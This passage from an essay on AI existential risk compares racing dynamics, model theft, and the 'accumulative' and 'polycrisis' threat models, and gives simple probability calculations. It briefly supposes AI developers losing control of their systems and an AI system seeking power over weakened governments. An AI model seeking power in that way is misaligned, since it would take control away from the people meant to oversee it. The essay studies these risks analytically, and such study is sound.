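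If the number of nuclear-armed states rose from nine to 20, the number of pairs that could fight would rise from 36 to 190. If each pair had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of war each year, the chance of at least one war in a given year would rise from 3.5 to 17 per cent. Most pairs have no quarrel, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

In the race to build AI, the least careful developer may decide the outcome for everybody. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AGI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even if every developer means well, they will disagree about what is safe, and the most optimistic will go ahead first. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues also quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that competing powers could end up playing "global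 Russian roulette". If five powers each took an independent 10 per cent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose control is about 41 per cent.

A developer that wants to be careful may no longer be able to if someone steals its work. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), Christiano argues that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies could not slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

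Countries race hardest when they expect the winner to dominate, so the danger of racing is not a simple argument for central control. If everyone believed that power would stay spread out, they would have less reason to cut corners or attack. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States avoid provoking a race and work with China on safety, and point out that China doesn't clearly seem to be racing yet. They also expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available computers in the long run. If so, restricting access can give people time to build defences but can't replace those defences.

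### Catastrophe through accumulation

Civilisation could also collapse without a decisive attack. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society over a long period until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, describes the problems AI causes as widespread and multiplying, but says that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Kasirzadeh disagrees with the many people who would take such a description as a reason to put the existential risk close to zero.

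Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2035. Fake videos have made it hard to know what is true, governments watch their citizens closely, and automated trading has made markets unstable. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She assumes that different AI systems damage different parts of society, that these parts depend on each other, and that each failure makes the next harder to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet. Someone who shares their view can reject the decisive hypothesis but still has to consider the accumulative one, because it doesn't require a superintelligence.

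Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, starts from assumptions even closer to the argument for low risk: no single actor dominates the world in the coming decades, change is slow enough for humans with AI tools to follow, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions. Bales argues that AI could still cause a "polycrisis", a set of harms that together do much more damage than they would separately.

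The main reason is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment could cause unrest that weakens the government. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is. Rich people could protect themselves from much of the damage and so have less reason to fix it. Repeated emergencies could also use up money and staff, as Covid did in Britain. At the peak of the pandemic, the health service had little capacity left for anything else.

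A simple model shows how quickly this can get worse. Suppose that crises arrive at random and that society can handle two at a time. If m is the number of crises per year multiplied by how many years each one lasts, the share of time with three or more in progress is

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2).

With one crisis a year, each lasting six months, society has more than it can handle about 1.4 per cent of the time. With four crises a year, this rises to 32 per cent, or to 76 per cent if each crisis takes a year to resolve because everyone is overstretched. AI could also speed up recovery. If it cut each crisis to six weeks, society would be overwhelmed only about 1.2 per cent of the time, even with four crises a year.

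Bales deliberately leaves out most of these benefits because he aims to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely. Neither he nor Kasirzadeh gives a probability. Their arguments are a good reason not to estimate each harm separately and add up the results, but they don't show how large the total should be.

The step from a severe crisis to a permanent catastrophe is the weakest part of Kasirzadeh's argument. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out by saying that today's world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid showed. But the world also recovered from Covid, partly because the same connections let scientists share data and countries ship vaccines. Bales relies less on physical collapse. He suggests that a weakened society might fail to stop a small group from taking lasting control, or might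 hand over so many decisions to AI that people could never take them back. Weakened governments would also find it harder to resist an AI system that did seek power. Spreading power widely could therefore bring harms that undo the protection it provides.

Mutual checks between AI systems would help with only some of these problems. An AI that guards a power grid can prevent a crisis by blocking an attack. But checks don't help when voters stop believing the same news, because there is no attacker to block. They can also make things worse if two automated defence systems each mistake the other's precautions for an attack. Spare capacity would help in more cases. For example, if engineers can restart a power grid one region at a time, they can limit a blackout whether an AI system or a storm caused it.
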